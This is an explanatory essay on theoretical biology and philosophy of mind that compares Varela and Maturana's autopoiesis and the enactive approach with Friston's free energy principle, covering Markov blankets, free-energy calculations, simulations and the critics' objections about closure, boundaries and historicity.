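# Varela's autopoiesis and Friston's free energy principle

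## What do autopoiesis and the free energy principle each say?

Autopoiesis and the free energy principle are two theories of what keeps a living thing in existence. Some researchers think that a statistical boundary, the central concept of the free energy principle, captures what a cell does when it makes itself, but others disagree.

Two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, set out the theory of autopoiesis in a 1973 essay. The free energy principle (FEP) comes from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. According to Millidge, Seth and Buckley's *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Friston and his colleagues first argued for it in 2006, chiefly as a theory of the brain, and from 2013 he recast it as a mathematical account of any system that stays distinct from its environment. Varela had died in May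 2001, as Edge reported when it published his piece *The Emergent Self* (2001), so every attempt to join the two theories has been made by other people.

### Autopoiesis

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) define a network of processes that produce components as autopoietic if the components do two things. First, they interact in ways that continually regenerate the network that produced them, which later writers call self-production. Second, they make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist by setting its boundaries, which is self-distinction.

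A bacterium meets both conditions. Its metabolism turns nutrients into enzymes, which keep the metabolism running and so replace enzymes that break down. Some of the products form a membrane, which keeps the reacting molecules close enough together to continue reacting. A car also has moving parts and a clear outline, but a factory made the parts, and driving the car does not make more.

A crystal growing in a saturated solution is a harder case, because it has order that nobody designed and a sharp edge, and it may well outlast any living organism. But its molecules come ready-made from the solution, and those already in the lattice don't produce new ones. Maturana and Varela define a crystal by the spatial relations between its parts, which can hold when nothing is happening, and a cell by relations of production, which last only as long as its processes continue. So a thing can persist,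 organize itself and have a boundary without being autopoietic.

Autopoietic theory distinguishes a system's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that makes the system the kind of thing it is, and the structure is the actual parts and relations that realize it at a given time. A living cell's structure changes constantly as the cell takes in molecules, breaks others down and repairs its membrane, but its organization stays the same. When the cell dies, nearly all its molecules remain for a while, but its organization is lost because they no longer produce one another. The fact that a body's temperature stays near 37 °C therefore describes its structure, and doesn't settle whether its parts keep remaking the network that makes them, which is a question about its organization.

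Maturana and Varela also distinguished strictly between what belongs to a system and what an observer adds to it. They held that purposes, functions, inputs and outputs belong to the observer's description. An outside event can perturb a cell, and the cell may change in a way that compensates, but calling the event an "input" treats the cell as a machine for producing something other than itself. They allowed this treatment for some ends but held that it does not reveal the autopoietic organization. They also made the bold claim that any physical system that is autopoietic is alive.

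### What the enactive approach added

Varela went on to found, with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, the enactive approach to the mind, which treats cognition as something that self-producing agents do in order to go on living. A theory of cognition has to explain how things can be better or worse for an agent, and the 1973 definition of autopoiesis can't do this because it only distinguishes systems that exist from those that have ceased to exist. If a bacterium could survive in either a weak sugar solution or a stronger one nearby, nothing in the definition makes the stronger one better *for the bacterium*. The rest of the original theory offered little help, because it treated purposes as something an observer attributes to the system.

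The first addition was operational closure, which Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) explain in *The Enactive Approach* through a procedure that a scientist could follow. She observes several processes and interferes with them one at a time. The interference might merely alter another process, as when she turns a thermostat up and the room settles at a higher temperature, or it might stop the other process altogether, as when she unplugs the air conditioning. She draws an arrow only when the other process stops, from the process she disturbed to the one that stopped. A set of processes is operationally closed if every process in it has at least one arrow arriving from another member and at least one going out to another member. In the cell, the membrane enables metabolism by keeping the catalysts from drifting apart, and metabolism enables the membrane by making the materials for its repair.

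A network that is closed in this sense can still depend on things outside it. A plant depends on sunlight, for example, but the sun does not depend on the plant, so the sun enables the network's processes without being part of the network. A scientist chooses which processes to study and can miss the loop by choosing the wrong ones, but a loop she does find is a fact about the processes.

Operational closure alone proved too easy to satisfy. Di Paolo and Thompson give the example of cellular automata, grids of squares that a computer updates by fixed rules. Each square's resting state can depend on the resting states of others, which makes the squares a closed network, but a trivial one. They therefore add a second condition, precariousness, which means that each process in the network would run down without the network. A precarious process may also have outside support, but that support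 alone must not be enough to keep it going. Enactive writers define autonomy as operational closure under precarious conditions. An autonomous living system is never at rest, because its parts are always failing and other parts are always compensating.

Autonomy gives a system something at stake, but only as an all-or-nothing norm. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate its states and its relation to the environment so as to turn away from the limits of its viability. An adaptive system registers that things are getting worse while there is still time to act, rather than simply withstanding whatever comes until something kills it. *Knowing the Knowing* (2022), an enactive study of meditation, describes this as a change from an "either-or" norm to a graded one.

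A system that is both autonomous and adaptive engages in sense-making: it deals with its surroundings as good or bad for itself. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards food. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that whether bacteria follow a chemical gradient often depends on whether they are "hungry", contrary to what biologists long assumed. Some species are not attracted to a chemical that excites their sensors as food does but that they cannot metabolize. This suggests that attraction depends on what the substance does for the cell, roughly as enactive theorists would expect.

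### Markov blankets

Friston approaches living things through statistics. He starts by separating a system from its environment according to which variables carry information about which others.

A Markov blanket is defined by conditional independence. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading skill, because older children have bigger feet and read better. But among children of the same age, shoe size doesn't predict reading skill, so the two are conditionally independent given age. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and outside of a system conditionally independent in the same way. Once the values of the blanket are known, observing the outside gives no further information about the inside, or vice versa.

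Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, work through a network of seven numbered variables, or nodes, in which an arrow stands for direct influence. To find the blanket of node 5, one collects

- its parents, the nodes that influence it: 2 and 3;
- its children, the nodes it influences: 6 and 7;
- the other parents of its children: 4.

The blanket is therefore nodes 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Node 1 is outside it because, for anyone who knows the values of those five nodes, also knowing node 1 doesn't improve a prediction of node 5.

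The presence of node 4 may seem odd, since it has no direct link to node 5. But suppose the lawn is wet. Either rain or a sprinkler could have done it, and news that the sprinkler was running makes rain less likely. Two causes that had nothing to do with each other become informative about each other once one knows their common effect. (Kirchhoff and colleagues label node 4 one of the "parents' children", which is a slip; Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, has the usual definition, with the parents of the children.)

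Friston then divides the blanket into sensory and active states. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states, which influence active states, which in turn influence external states, forming a loop of perception and action. Sensory and active states may also influence each other. There is no direct influence between internal and external states, from external to active states, or from internal to sensory states. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) gives the example of vision, in which the position of an object is an external state, the light falling on the retina belongs to the blanket, and activity in the visual cortex is internal. For a cell, Friston assigns the contents to the internal states, the surface membrane to the sensory states, and the protein filaments beneath the membrane, which can push it, to the active states. The sensory and active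 states are close to the inputs and outputs that Maturana and Varela left to the observer.

The rule about parents and children suits a fixed diagram, but Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, warn against applying it directly to the influences among variables that change over time. In such a system, the missing influences and the conditional independence are separate conditions, and the principle covers only systems that satisfy both. Shifting boundaries pose another problem. In 2013 Friston denied that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes such difficulties to the "static" blankets of the earlier literature and allows the boundary to move.

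### Free energy

Suppose now that a system has a blanket, so that it meets the world only through its sensory states. Variational free energy measures how badly a sensory state fits, given what the system in effect expects and believes. Despite the name, it is not the free energy of physics. Its formula is

F = −ln p(s) + KL[q(φ) ‖ p(φ|s)].

Here s is the sensory state, φ stands for the external states that might have caused it, and p is a generative model, which assigns probabilities to external states and to the sensations they would produce. The first term, −ln p(s), is surprise, which is larger when the sensory state is less probable under the model. In the second term, q(φ) represents the beliefs about external states that the internal states encode, and p(φ|s) is the correct posterior, the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give after that sensation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence,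 measures the mismatch between them. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprise.

"Belief" and "model" have a minimal sense here. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that an organism can be a model of its world without containing one. For example, a fish's physiology reflects the properties of the water it lives in.

For example, an organism can be somewhere warm or somewhere cold, and its model gives warm a prior probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Its sensor reads "high" with probability 0.8 in a warm place and 0.2 in a cold one. A "low" reading therefore has probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and its surprise is −ln 0.26 = 1.347. After a "low" reading, the correct belief in "warm" by Bayes' rule is 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.692.

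| Step | Reading | Belief in "warm" | Surprise | Mismatch | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs still at the prior | low | 0.900 | 1.347 | 0.124 | 1.471 |
| After updating beliefs | low | 0.692 | 1.347 | 0 | 1.347 |
| After acting, beliefs not yet revised | high | 0.692 | 0.301 | 0.513 | 0.814 |
| After updating again | high | 0.973 | 0.301 | 0 | 0.301 |

Perception, the change from the first row to the second, removes the mismatch. Revising beliefs further cannot lower free energy below 1.347, because the reading itself is improbable under the model. To go lower, the organism has to change the reading, for example by moving until the sensor reads "high". Surprise then falls to 0.301. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that action can change only the surprise, but in this example it also changes the mismatch until the organism updates its beliefs to fit the new reading. Active inference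 describes perception and action as these two ways of lowering free energy.

The model stays fixed throughout, and it determines whether the organism has reason to move. For an arctic organism with the opposite prior, 0.9 for cold, the same "low" reading has a surprise of only 0.301, so the organism has no reason to move. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a land animal keeps back from a riverbank because, under its model, creatures of its kind are not found in water. The free energy principle treats what enactive theorists call good or bad for the organism as probable or improbable for that kind of organism.

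### From persisting to appearing to infer

In Friston's general argument, the prior of 0.9 comes from the system's own long-run behaviour. This step relies on his second large assumption.

In his 2013 paper, Friston assumes that if one records a system for long enough, the share of time it spends in each of its possible states settles to a fixed value. He treats these shares as probabilities. In a non-equilibrium steady state, the probabilities no longer change, but the system needs a continuing supply of energy to stay away from equilibrium. A cup of coffee that has cooled to room temperature, by contrast, has settled at equilibrium. Millidge and colleagues give the physical example of convection cells, which form in a liquid heated from below. They compare the steady distribution of an organism's states to its phenotype, the recognizable pattern that lasts while the details vary.

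The mathematics then runs in three steps. First, if the probabilities hold still although random disturbances keep scattering the system, its average motion must make up for the scattering. Friston and colleagues write the motion as

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x), with ℑ(x) = −ln p(x).

The term with Γ, which reflects the strength of the disturbances, moves the system towards its more probable states. The term with Q circulates the system among equally probable states without changing their probability. Friston compares the combined path to a winding track up a mountain.

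External states do not directly influence internal or active states, so the motion of internal and active states depends only on internal states and the Markov blanket. On average, this motion still leads towards the states in which the system is usually found.

The last step is an interpretation. Each blanket state has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. One can treat the average internal state as encoding this distribution, q(φ). Under this interpretation, the motion of internal and active states lowers free energy, and the system looks as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations and acting on the result.

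According to earlier versions of the free energy argument, a system that failed to minimize free energy could not go on existing. Friston found this somewhat tautological and reversed it in 2013, writing that any system that exists "will appear to" minimize free energy. In 2020, Friston and colleagues wrote that anything at a non-equilibrium steady state "can be construed as" performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference. Taken literally, these claims are about how a persisting thing can be described, and they do not require that anything inside it calculates.

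Recent accounts use the same framing. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* derives the lowering of free energy from a blanket and a steady state, and *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists the blanket among the principle's assumptions. Friston and colleagues explicitly say that they stipulate both conditions. Millidge and colleagues call the steady state an axiom, since the theory usually covers only how a system behaves at steady state, not whether it has one or how it gets there. They grant that this is a special case.

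## How did Allen, Friston, Kirchhoff and their co-authors join the two?

Friston made the first link in the 2013 paper that extended the free energy principle beyond the brain. He claimed that any system "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity" if it has a Markov blanket and is ergodic, meaning that its long-run behaviour settles. Friston thought that almost any real system would meet both conditions. Many forces fade quickly with distance, so two distant things affect each other only through what lies between them, which serves as a Markov blanket. He listed autopoiesis among the attributes of biological self-organization, which he concluded "is not as remarkable as one might think".

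### The primordial soup

Friston supported the claim with a computer simulation of a "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, which he compared to large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that fluctuated chaotically. The subsystems repelled each other strongly when very close and attracted each other weakly when their electrochemical states matched. Another force pulled them all towards the centre.

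After 2,048 seconds of simulated time, Friston looked for a Markov blanket. He recorded which subsystems had interacted during the last 256 seconds, treated the eight most interconnected as internal, and applied the rule about parents and children to find their blanket. The blanket surrounded the eight in space, with the active subsystems beneath the sensory ones, much as a cell's protein filaments lie beneath its membrane. The rule would have returned a blanket for any eight subsystems, so the new result here is the layered arrangement.

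Friston then tested whether the internal subsystems carried information about events beyond the blanket. He used their activity over the last 512 seconds to predict the movements of 82 external subsystems, and repeated the analysis with those movements reversed in time, which destroys any real relationship. Five of the real predictions beat the best of the reversed ones. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the binomial probability of six or more such successes. The probability of five or more is about 0.0034, which is still small. He acknowledged that the test does not show whether the internal subsystems were registering outside events or causing them.

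In a last experiment, Friston stopped the internal, active or sensory subsystems from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. Over the next 512 seconds, an undamaged cluster kept its shape, while each damaged one broke up. He called these results "a testament to autopoiesis or self-creation", because the cluster needed its own activity to keep its shape.

This resembles precariousness, since the pattern fails when its parts stop acting on one another. But the soup has the same 128 subsystems at the end as at the start. When the cluster breaks up, its members drift away and continue to exist. The simulation never makes or replaces a subsystem, so it can't show the production of components that Maturana and Varela required. By their definition the cluster is closer to a crystal than to a cell, and Friston describes its arrangement as "quasicrystalline".

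### Where prior beliefs come from

Allen and Friston (2016), in *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, used enactive ideas to compare theories of predictive processing, in which the brain predicts its sensations and corrects its errors. They arranged these theories along a range from cognitivist to enactive. At the cognitivist end, one module in the brain receives a copy of a motor command and predicts the resulting sensation, and another compares the prediction with the actual sensation. Further along, predictions and errors pass through the whole brain, with no central comparator. Other theories add signals from the heart and gut, but only as something for the brain to model, so a brain in a vat could manage equally well given the right signals. Allen and Friston put the free energy principle at the enactive end, where the whole organism, in its surroundings, is the model.

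They asked where an organism's prior beliefs come from. If an agent's only aim is to avoid prediction errors, it seems it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. One could reply that people have a prior belief that they will not be alone in dark rooms, but a theorist who may add whatever prior fits the behaviour can "explain" any behaviour.

Allen and Friston answer that the priors depend on the kind of organism. To stay alive, an organism has to keep returning to certain states, and its body and way of life embody the expectation that it will. A cave bat expects dark caves, whereas a human expects the company of other people and would find it surprising to stay in a dark room permanently. This restricts theorists to priors that match how such creatures actually live. It does not explain how they came to live that way, so Allen and Friston appeal to evolution for that.

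They then derive four properties that any organism must have:

1. *Ergodicity*. A living thing limits the entropy of its states, meaning how widely they spread, and so returns to some states more often than others.
2. *A Markov blanket*. Something must separate the organism from its surroundings.
3. *Active inference*. The blanket creates a loop of perception and action. Over time, average surprise equals entropy, so a system with limited entropy appears to keep surprise low, and one can treat its internal states as a model of the outside.
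4. *Autopoiesis*. Active states change external states, but external states do not change them directly. Internal states help to drive the active states, which therefore appear to limit the organism's entropy and maintain its internal states and blanket.

The first step already assumes that the organism's states stay within limits. The fourth step adds only that the organism's own active states appear to keep them there. "Autopoiesis" in this argument therefore means that a system's activity preserves the usual distribution of its states. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) use the word in the same way in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*. They call internal and blanket states autopoietic because the motion of internal and active states maintains their probability distribution.

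That is a claim about a system's structure, like the claim that a body stays near 37 °C. A thermostat and a heater similarly keep a room within limits, but they don't build each other. Allen and Friston do start from the original idea of a cell that creates and maintains its own surface, but they then say that the technical name for this boundary is a Markov blanket. A cell has to build its membrane out of molecules, whereas a set of variables can statistically shield the inside from the outside whether or not anything inside produced them.

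### Pendulums and riverbanks

Kirchhoff and colleagues recognized that a Markov blanket is not enough to make a system autonomous. Their example comes from the 17th-century physicist Christiaan Huygens, who noticed that pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. Each pendulum moves the beam slightly, and the beam moves the other pendulum. If we know the motion of the beam, the motion of one pendulum gives no further information about the other, so the beam is a Markov blanket. Because each pendulum's state can be worked out from the other's, Kirchhoff and colleagues say that each infers the other, which they call "mere active inference". A pendulum cannot change its situation, because its next movement depends entirely on its present one.

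In "adaptive active inference", by contrast, an organism chooses among possible actions by comparing their expected free energy, which is roughly the surprise and uncertainty it would expect to follow from each. To do this, it needs a model that extends into the future.

Kirchhoff and colleagues illustrate this with a land animal at a riverbank. The animal can't swim, so it can't safely learn about the river by entering it. If it has no prior beliefs about water, it has a reason to jump in, because doing so would resolve its uncertainty. If it jumps in and drowns, natural selection favours relatives that expect not to find themselves in water, and this prior protects them without their having to learn it themselves.

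Kirchhoff and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean this ability to regulate oneself and one's relation to a changing environment. Enactive theorists would call that adaptivity, and they also require operational closure and precariousness. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that the ultimate goal of adaptive inference is to become like a pendulum, in a world so predictable that nothing remains to be decided. They cite the sea squirt, which digests its own brain once it has attached to a suitable spot. Enactive theory, by contrast, holds that a living system can never reach such rest.

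Kirchhoff and colleagues nevertheless translate the main enactive terms into their own. Operational closure becomes having a Markov blanket, and sense-making becomes adaptive active inference. The first translation helps with what Varela called an "intriguing paradox": an organism must set itself apart from its environment while continuing to draw energy from it. With a Markov blanket, both can be true, since it separates the two while letting each influence the other indirectly.

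But closure requires more than separation and exchange. Di Paolo and Thompson's scientist draws an arrow between two processes only if stopping one stops the other. If she holds the beam still, the pendulums lose their common rhythm, but each can go on swinging. So although the beam is a blanket, it and the pendulums do not form a closed network.

The translation of sense-making is more promising. Sense-making involves telling apart situations that an organism could survive equally well, such as the weak and strong sugar solutions. The riverbank offers a choice between life and death, but expected free energy is a matter of degree, so it could in principle rank the sugar solutions too. That ranking depends on what is probable for bacteria of that kind, so it may not mean that one solution is *better for the bacterium*.

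### Blankets within blankets

Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that an organism's autonomy consists of Markov blankets nested inside larger ones. Organelles have blankets, as do the cells that contain them, and so on up to organs and whole animals. The outermost blanket can extend beyond the skin to include the air bubbles that a water boatman carries for breathing, and it can change form, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. They admit they have not shown that small blankets assemble themselves into larger ones, and they refer readers to separate simulations.

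Palacios and colleagues, including Friston and Kirchhoff, published those simulations in 2020. They began with 16 identical cells, each with its own blanket. Every cell had the same built-in prior, which specified that it was an internal, active or sensory cell, but not which one. Each type released its own chemical signal, which weakened with distance. Active cells expected to exchange signals with both other types, while internal and sensory cells did not expect to exchange signals with each other. Each cell inferred its type from the signals it detected, released the matching signal and moved to where the signals best fitted its expectations.

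The cells settled into a layered cluster, with one internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. The priors specified neither this layout nor the number of cells of each type.

The second simulation represented 16 groups of 16 cells and gave each cell an additional prior about its group's role in a larger whole. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated only one group in full and assumed that the other 15 behaved like it on average. The cells settled into their roles within the group quickly but took longer to converge on the group's role. The groups then formed a larger cluster with its own blanket.

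So nesting can emerge, but under priors that Palacios and colleagues describe as "carefully crafted". The priors already specify which types of cell may signal to which, and this pattern of influences defines a Markov blanket. Changing how fast the signals fade, or how readily the cells move, alters the final arrangement. If the cells start too far from that arrangement, they may never form a boundary. Palacios and colleagues therefore deny that every collection of things minimizing free energy will organize itself in this way, and they attribute the origin of the priors to natural selection. As in Friston's soup, all the parts exist from the start. The cells move and take on roles, but they do not make new cells or the material for a membrane.

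### The problem of breadth

Kirchhoff and colleagues write that "any Markov blanketed system will embody recurrent processes of autopoietic self-generation". They also say that the pendulums have a Markov blanket, so the claim applies to the pendulums. But the pendulums don't produce each other or the beam. So either the claim is false, or "autopoietic self-generation" no longer means that a network produces itself.

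The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference does not solve this problem. It implies that the pendulums are not autonomous, because they cannot plan, but they still count as operationally closed on this translation.

Friston had raised the problem of breadth in 2013, when he asked whether a universe full of Markov blankets meant "lifelike behaviour everywhere". He conjectured that living things have blankets with especially low entropy, but noted that a petrified stone also has low entropy. He added that living things may be special in that they move among their states while revisiting only a limited number. *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023), a later account of the principle's physics, applies the principle even to stones, on some timescales, and states that the principle has "nothing instructive to say" about where life begins.

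Other authors tried to narrow the principle with ideas from outside it. In *Where There is Life There is Mind*, Kirchhoff and Froese (2017) object to an "overly generous" reading on which minimizing free energy is enough for some form of mind. On that reading, pendulum clocks and social networks would have minds of a sort, and the principle could no longer explain how life and mind are related. They therefore restrict minds to living things, and define life by autopoiesis and adaptivity.

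The most detailed repair comes from van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*. They describe a pebble in the terms of the free energy principle, with its surface molecules as sensory states, the molecules next to them as active states and the rest as internal states. They then look for something in the principle that would exclude it:

- Requiring active states does not help, because the pebble affects its surroundings, for example by giving off heat.
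- Requiring a wide range of internal states makes the difference one of degree. A large shingle beach, which one can also treat as having a blanket, might vary as much as a bacterium.
- Requiring a non-equilibrium steady state excludes the pebble, which needs no supply of energy to remain a pebble. But some other lifeless systems pass this test, and organisms pass it only approximately, because they grow and change.

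Precarious operational closure distinguishes a cell from pebbles in a river. The river carries the pebbles along, and they wear down as they strike other stones, but this wear does not keep the river flowing or the pebbles moving, so the enabling processes do not form a loop. In a cell, metabolism and the membrane enable each other.

Van Es and Kirchhoff then try to express closure in the language of free energy. They treat each process as having its own blanket, inside a larger blanket around the network, and say that one process enables another when its active states largely determine the other's sensory states. They find several gaps in this account. A beach made of pebbles also has blankets within a blanket. Coupling between two systems runs in both directions, while enabling can run in only one. Coupled systems may also inhibit rather than enable each other.

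Precariousness also causes problems for the translation. A steady state that depends on continual exchange captures the precariousness of the whole network fairly well. But for single processes, the translation implies that when one stops, those it enables receive highly surprising input and stop too, until the entire network has stopped. Real networks can be more robust, because a process may have several supports and survive the loss of one. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the free energy principle can emulate only "a limited version of autonomy".

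### Absorbing autopoiesis, allowing it or needing it

The strongest proposal for joining the two theories is that the free energy principle subsumes autopoiesis, so that anything with a Markov blanket and a steady state must produce itself. Friston's 2013 paper and the four properties in Allen and Friston suggest this. The pendulums and the pebble are strong evidence against it, unless we redefine "autopoiesis". *Bringing Forth Within* (2020) quotes a weaker claim by Kirchhoff, that "the process of autopoiesis is a process that minimizes free energy". This could be true even if some systems that minimize free energy don't produce themselves.

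A more modest claim is that the theories are compatible. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (2016) finds common ground in the view that life and mind share the same basic principles, and in both theories' focus on how living things maintain themselves. For the two to be compatible, cells need only meet the assumptions of the free energy principle while producing themselves. But the principle would then explain little about self-production in particular. Allen and Friston compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which no experiment could refute by itself and which scientists have to supplement with a theory of the system they are studying.

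Kirchhoff and Froese, and later van Es and Kirchhoff, imply instead that the free energy principle needs enactive concepts to single out living things. The work on pebbles supports this best, since the enactive idea of processes that enable one another separated the pebble from the cell. On this view, enactive theory identifies the organism, and the free energy principle describes how it behaves. Guénin--Carlut, who had earlier suggested that the principle reproduces the core of autopoiesis, proposes a similar division in *A Tale of Two Principles* (2026). He uses Friston's version for what a system does within an existing organization, and a separate "relational" version for how the system builds that organization.

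## Why do Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer say the two do not fit, and what has been answered?

In 2022, Di Paolo and Thompson joined Randall Beer, who had studied autopoiesis in cellular automata, to argue that the free energy principle does not fit the enactive approach. They accepted that free energy models can help to analyse particular data, and they did not claim to prove that every future version of the principle must fail. They divided their objections by severity into "challenges" and "incompatibilities". Further work might resolve a challenge without changing either theory's basic assumptions, whereas resolving an incompatibility would require giving up one of those assumptions.

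### Persistence and self-production

The three critics first argue that Friston and his co-authors describe something other than autopoiesis. A system can hold together, organize itself and last, as a crystal does, without regenerating the network that produces it. In Friston's mathematics, nothing needs regenerating once the system reaches a steady state, and the blanket exists because the theorist assumed it.

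In a living cell, self-production and self-distinction depend on each other, whereas in the free energy principle the blanket and the steady state are independent assumptions. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer note that Friston met this problem in 2019, when he tried to connect blankets with structures that exist only while matter and energy flow through them. He acknowledged that this flow conflicts with the assumption that a system keeps returning to the same set of states, and left the problem open.

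Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, reply that Markov blankets can represent self-production if each process in the network has its own, as van Es and Kirchhoff had proposed. They argue that if the whole system also chooses its actions by their expected free energy, it will produce itself and set itself apart from its surroundings. They make this case informally and leave the mathematical models to future research.

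Their account explains how existing processes might keep one another going, but not how a network makes new components. When an enzyme breaks down, the cell has to build another one. A modeller could represent this by tracking the enzyme's concentration, but the equations would have to specify which reactions make the enzyme. That information comes from chemistry, not from drawing a Markov blanket around the enzyme.

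### Closure and boundaries

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer also reject translating operational closure as having a Markov blanket. A blanket describes which variables carry information about which others, while closure depends on which processes would stop if others stopped.

They add that an organism sets itself apart from its environment through processes inside it as well as at its surface. These internal processes often act on influences that have already entered. For example, bacteria have an immune system, CRISPR-Cas, that defends them against viruses, and warm-blooded animals sweat and shiver to control their temperature. The critics argue that even a cell membrane is one of the processes in the closed network, not the network's edge.

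Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer list many exchanges that they think cross an organism's boundary without the mediation a Markov blanket requires. Water enters by osmosis, bacteria acquire genes from one another, and radiation passes straight through the skin. They add that weightlessness makes a cosmonaut's body less dense, rather than *informing* the body that it should become so.

Both sides have used insects that breathe underwater from a bubble of air, but they put the boundary in different places. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the water boatman's bubble as part of its blanket, while the critics list such insects among the unmediated cases. Suppose that oxygen passes from the water into the bubble, and from the bubble into the insect. If we know how much oxygen is in the bubble, we learn nothing more about the insect's present supply by measuring the water, so the bubble can act as a blanket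 for oxygen. But the critics treat whatever lies within an organism's bounding surfaces as internal. If we record only the state of the insect's body wall, the oxygen in the bubble may still help to predict the oxygen inside, so the body wall is not a blanket.

By the test for closure, the bubble plausibly belongs to the insect's closed network. The bubble keeps the insect breathing, and the insect refills the bubble by returning to the surface for air. If either process stopped, the other probably would too. The bubble can also be a blanket, but for a different reason.

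Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer also argue that what counts as information can change through learning. An expert potter, for example, learns to prepare different clays differently, and in doing so comes to notice cues that meant nothing before. What counts as doing the job well depends partly on the clay. Modellers who start with fixed sensory states assume that this learning has already happened.

The critics call the mismatch over boundaries a challenge, because much of it depends on what "internal" and "external" mean. In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) suggests reading these as "tracking" and "tracked". The state of the gut, for example, is external to the brain states that track it, although both are inside the body. This reading answers many of the critics' examples, since an influence can cross the skin without crossing the blanket. But it also means that a blanket need not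 be an organism's boundary.

### Where does the blanket lie?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that the literature has confused two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables in a scientist's diagram. It shows which other variables one can ignore when predicting a given variable. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and the world. The mathematics of Pearl blankets is well established, but it doesn't show that Friston blankets exist.

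They find both uses in Allen and Friston's paper. Allen and Friston write on one page that a system's boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, and on the next that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Bruineberg and colleagues call this reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing.

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A blow from a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. If we treat the brain's command as the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is another parent of that child, so the usual rule puts the hammer in the patient's blanket. If we treat the spinal neurons as internal instead, the blanket includes anything else that could move the leg, such as another person's kick.

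Adding detail also moves the blanket. The hammer acts on a tendon, and if we add the tendon to the first diagram, it takes the hammer's place in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the location of a blanket depends at least partly on the modeller's choices. They find such choices in Friston's primordial soup simulation too, where he built the diagram from electrochemical influences alone and left out the mechanical forces.

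Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, had already accepted that an organism has many blankets, that they change, and that which ones we emphasize depends on what we want to explain. A notebook can be inside a boundary drawn around a person and their notes but outside one drawn around their body. Clark sees this as an advantage because he thinks minds can extend beyond the skin. But this flexibility gives less support to the idea that a blanket captures what a cell makes, since the cell builds the same membrane whatever we want to explain.

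In *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), Vicente Raja and colleagues also objected that theorists place blankets ad hoc. Ramstead restates their main argument as saying that the free energy principle applies only to systems with blankets, and some interesting systems have none, so it does not apply to them. He accepts the logic but rejects the claim that some interesting systems lack blankets.

Ramstead cites a mathematical proof that blankets become almost certain as systems gain variables. The proof uses "soft" blankets, which let some influence through. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, and it approaches zero as the system grows. Ramstead suggests that even a candle flame, which Friston had excluded in 2013, may have a soft blanket. Ramstead applies the result to "essentially all systems", but the title of the paper containing the proof limits it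 to sparsely coupled ones, in which most variables do not directly affect one another.

If the result holds as widely as Ramstead says, it answers the objection that blankets are rare. But it makes the problem of placement worse, because the more common blankets are, the less we learn about a cell from knowing that it has one.

### Steady states and history

The critics' most serious objection concerns historicity. They call a system historical when changes in its variables, constraints or laws of motion change what is possible for it. A system can move from one state to another without being historical in this sense.

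Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that adaptivity requires an organism to change more than its state. Suppose an organism is on a course that will kill it. If fixed laws and its present state determine what it does next, it will stay on that course. To escape, it has to change something else, such as how it interacts with its surroundings. This changes how it moves among its states, and so how likely it is to be in each of them. Those probabilities cannot change in a non-equilibrium steady state, so the critics call adaptivity and the steady state incompatible.

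This argument is less convincing for simple organisms, because a modeller can treat a constraint as a variable that changes slowly. When a bacterium becomes less sensitive to a chemical, for example, we can add its sensitivity to the model as a variable with its own fixed law. The enlarged model may then have a steady state, even though the bacterium has adapted.

The argument is stronger when an organism acquires possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand. The critics mention habits, skills, language and trauma. Even a familiar skill can change the probabilities. Someone who learns to drive at 30 and then drives for an hour a day goes from spending none of their time driving to about 4% of it. Nobody could predict the later figure from a record of the first 30 years.

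One possible reply is to consider a longer period. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly does not keep returning to its earlier states, but Clark proposed treating its whole life cycle as a strategy for minimizing free energy. The critics answer that Clark himself noticed a conflict with the steady-state assumption. They add that a lifelong steady state would require fixed probabilities for moving from one activity to another. Everything a person does would then be statistically routine, and nobody could take up a new activity or abandon an old one for good. Each insect also goes through metamorphosis only once, and the pattern repeats across generations, so a steady state would describe the lineage better than the individual.

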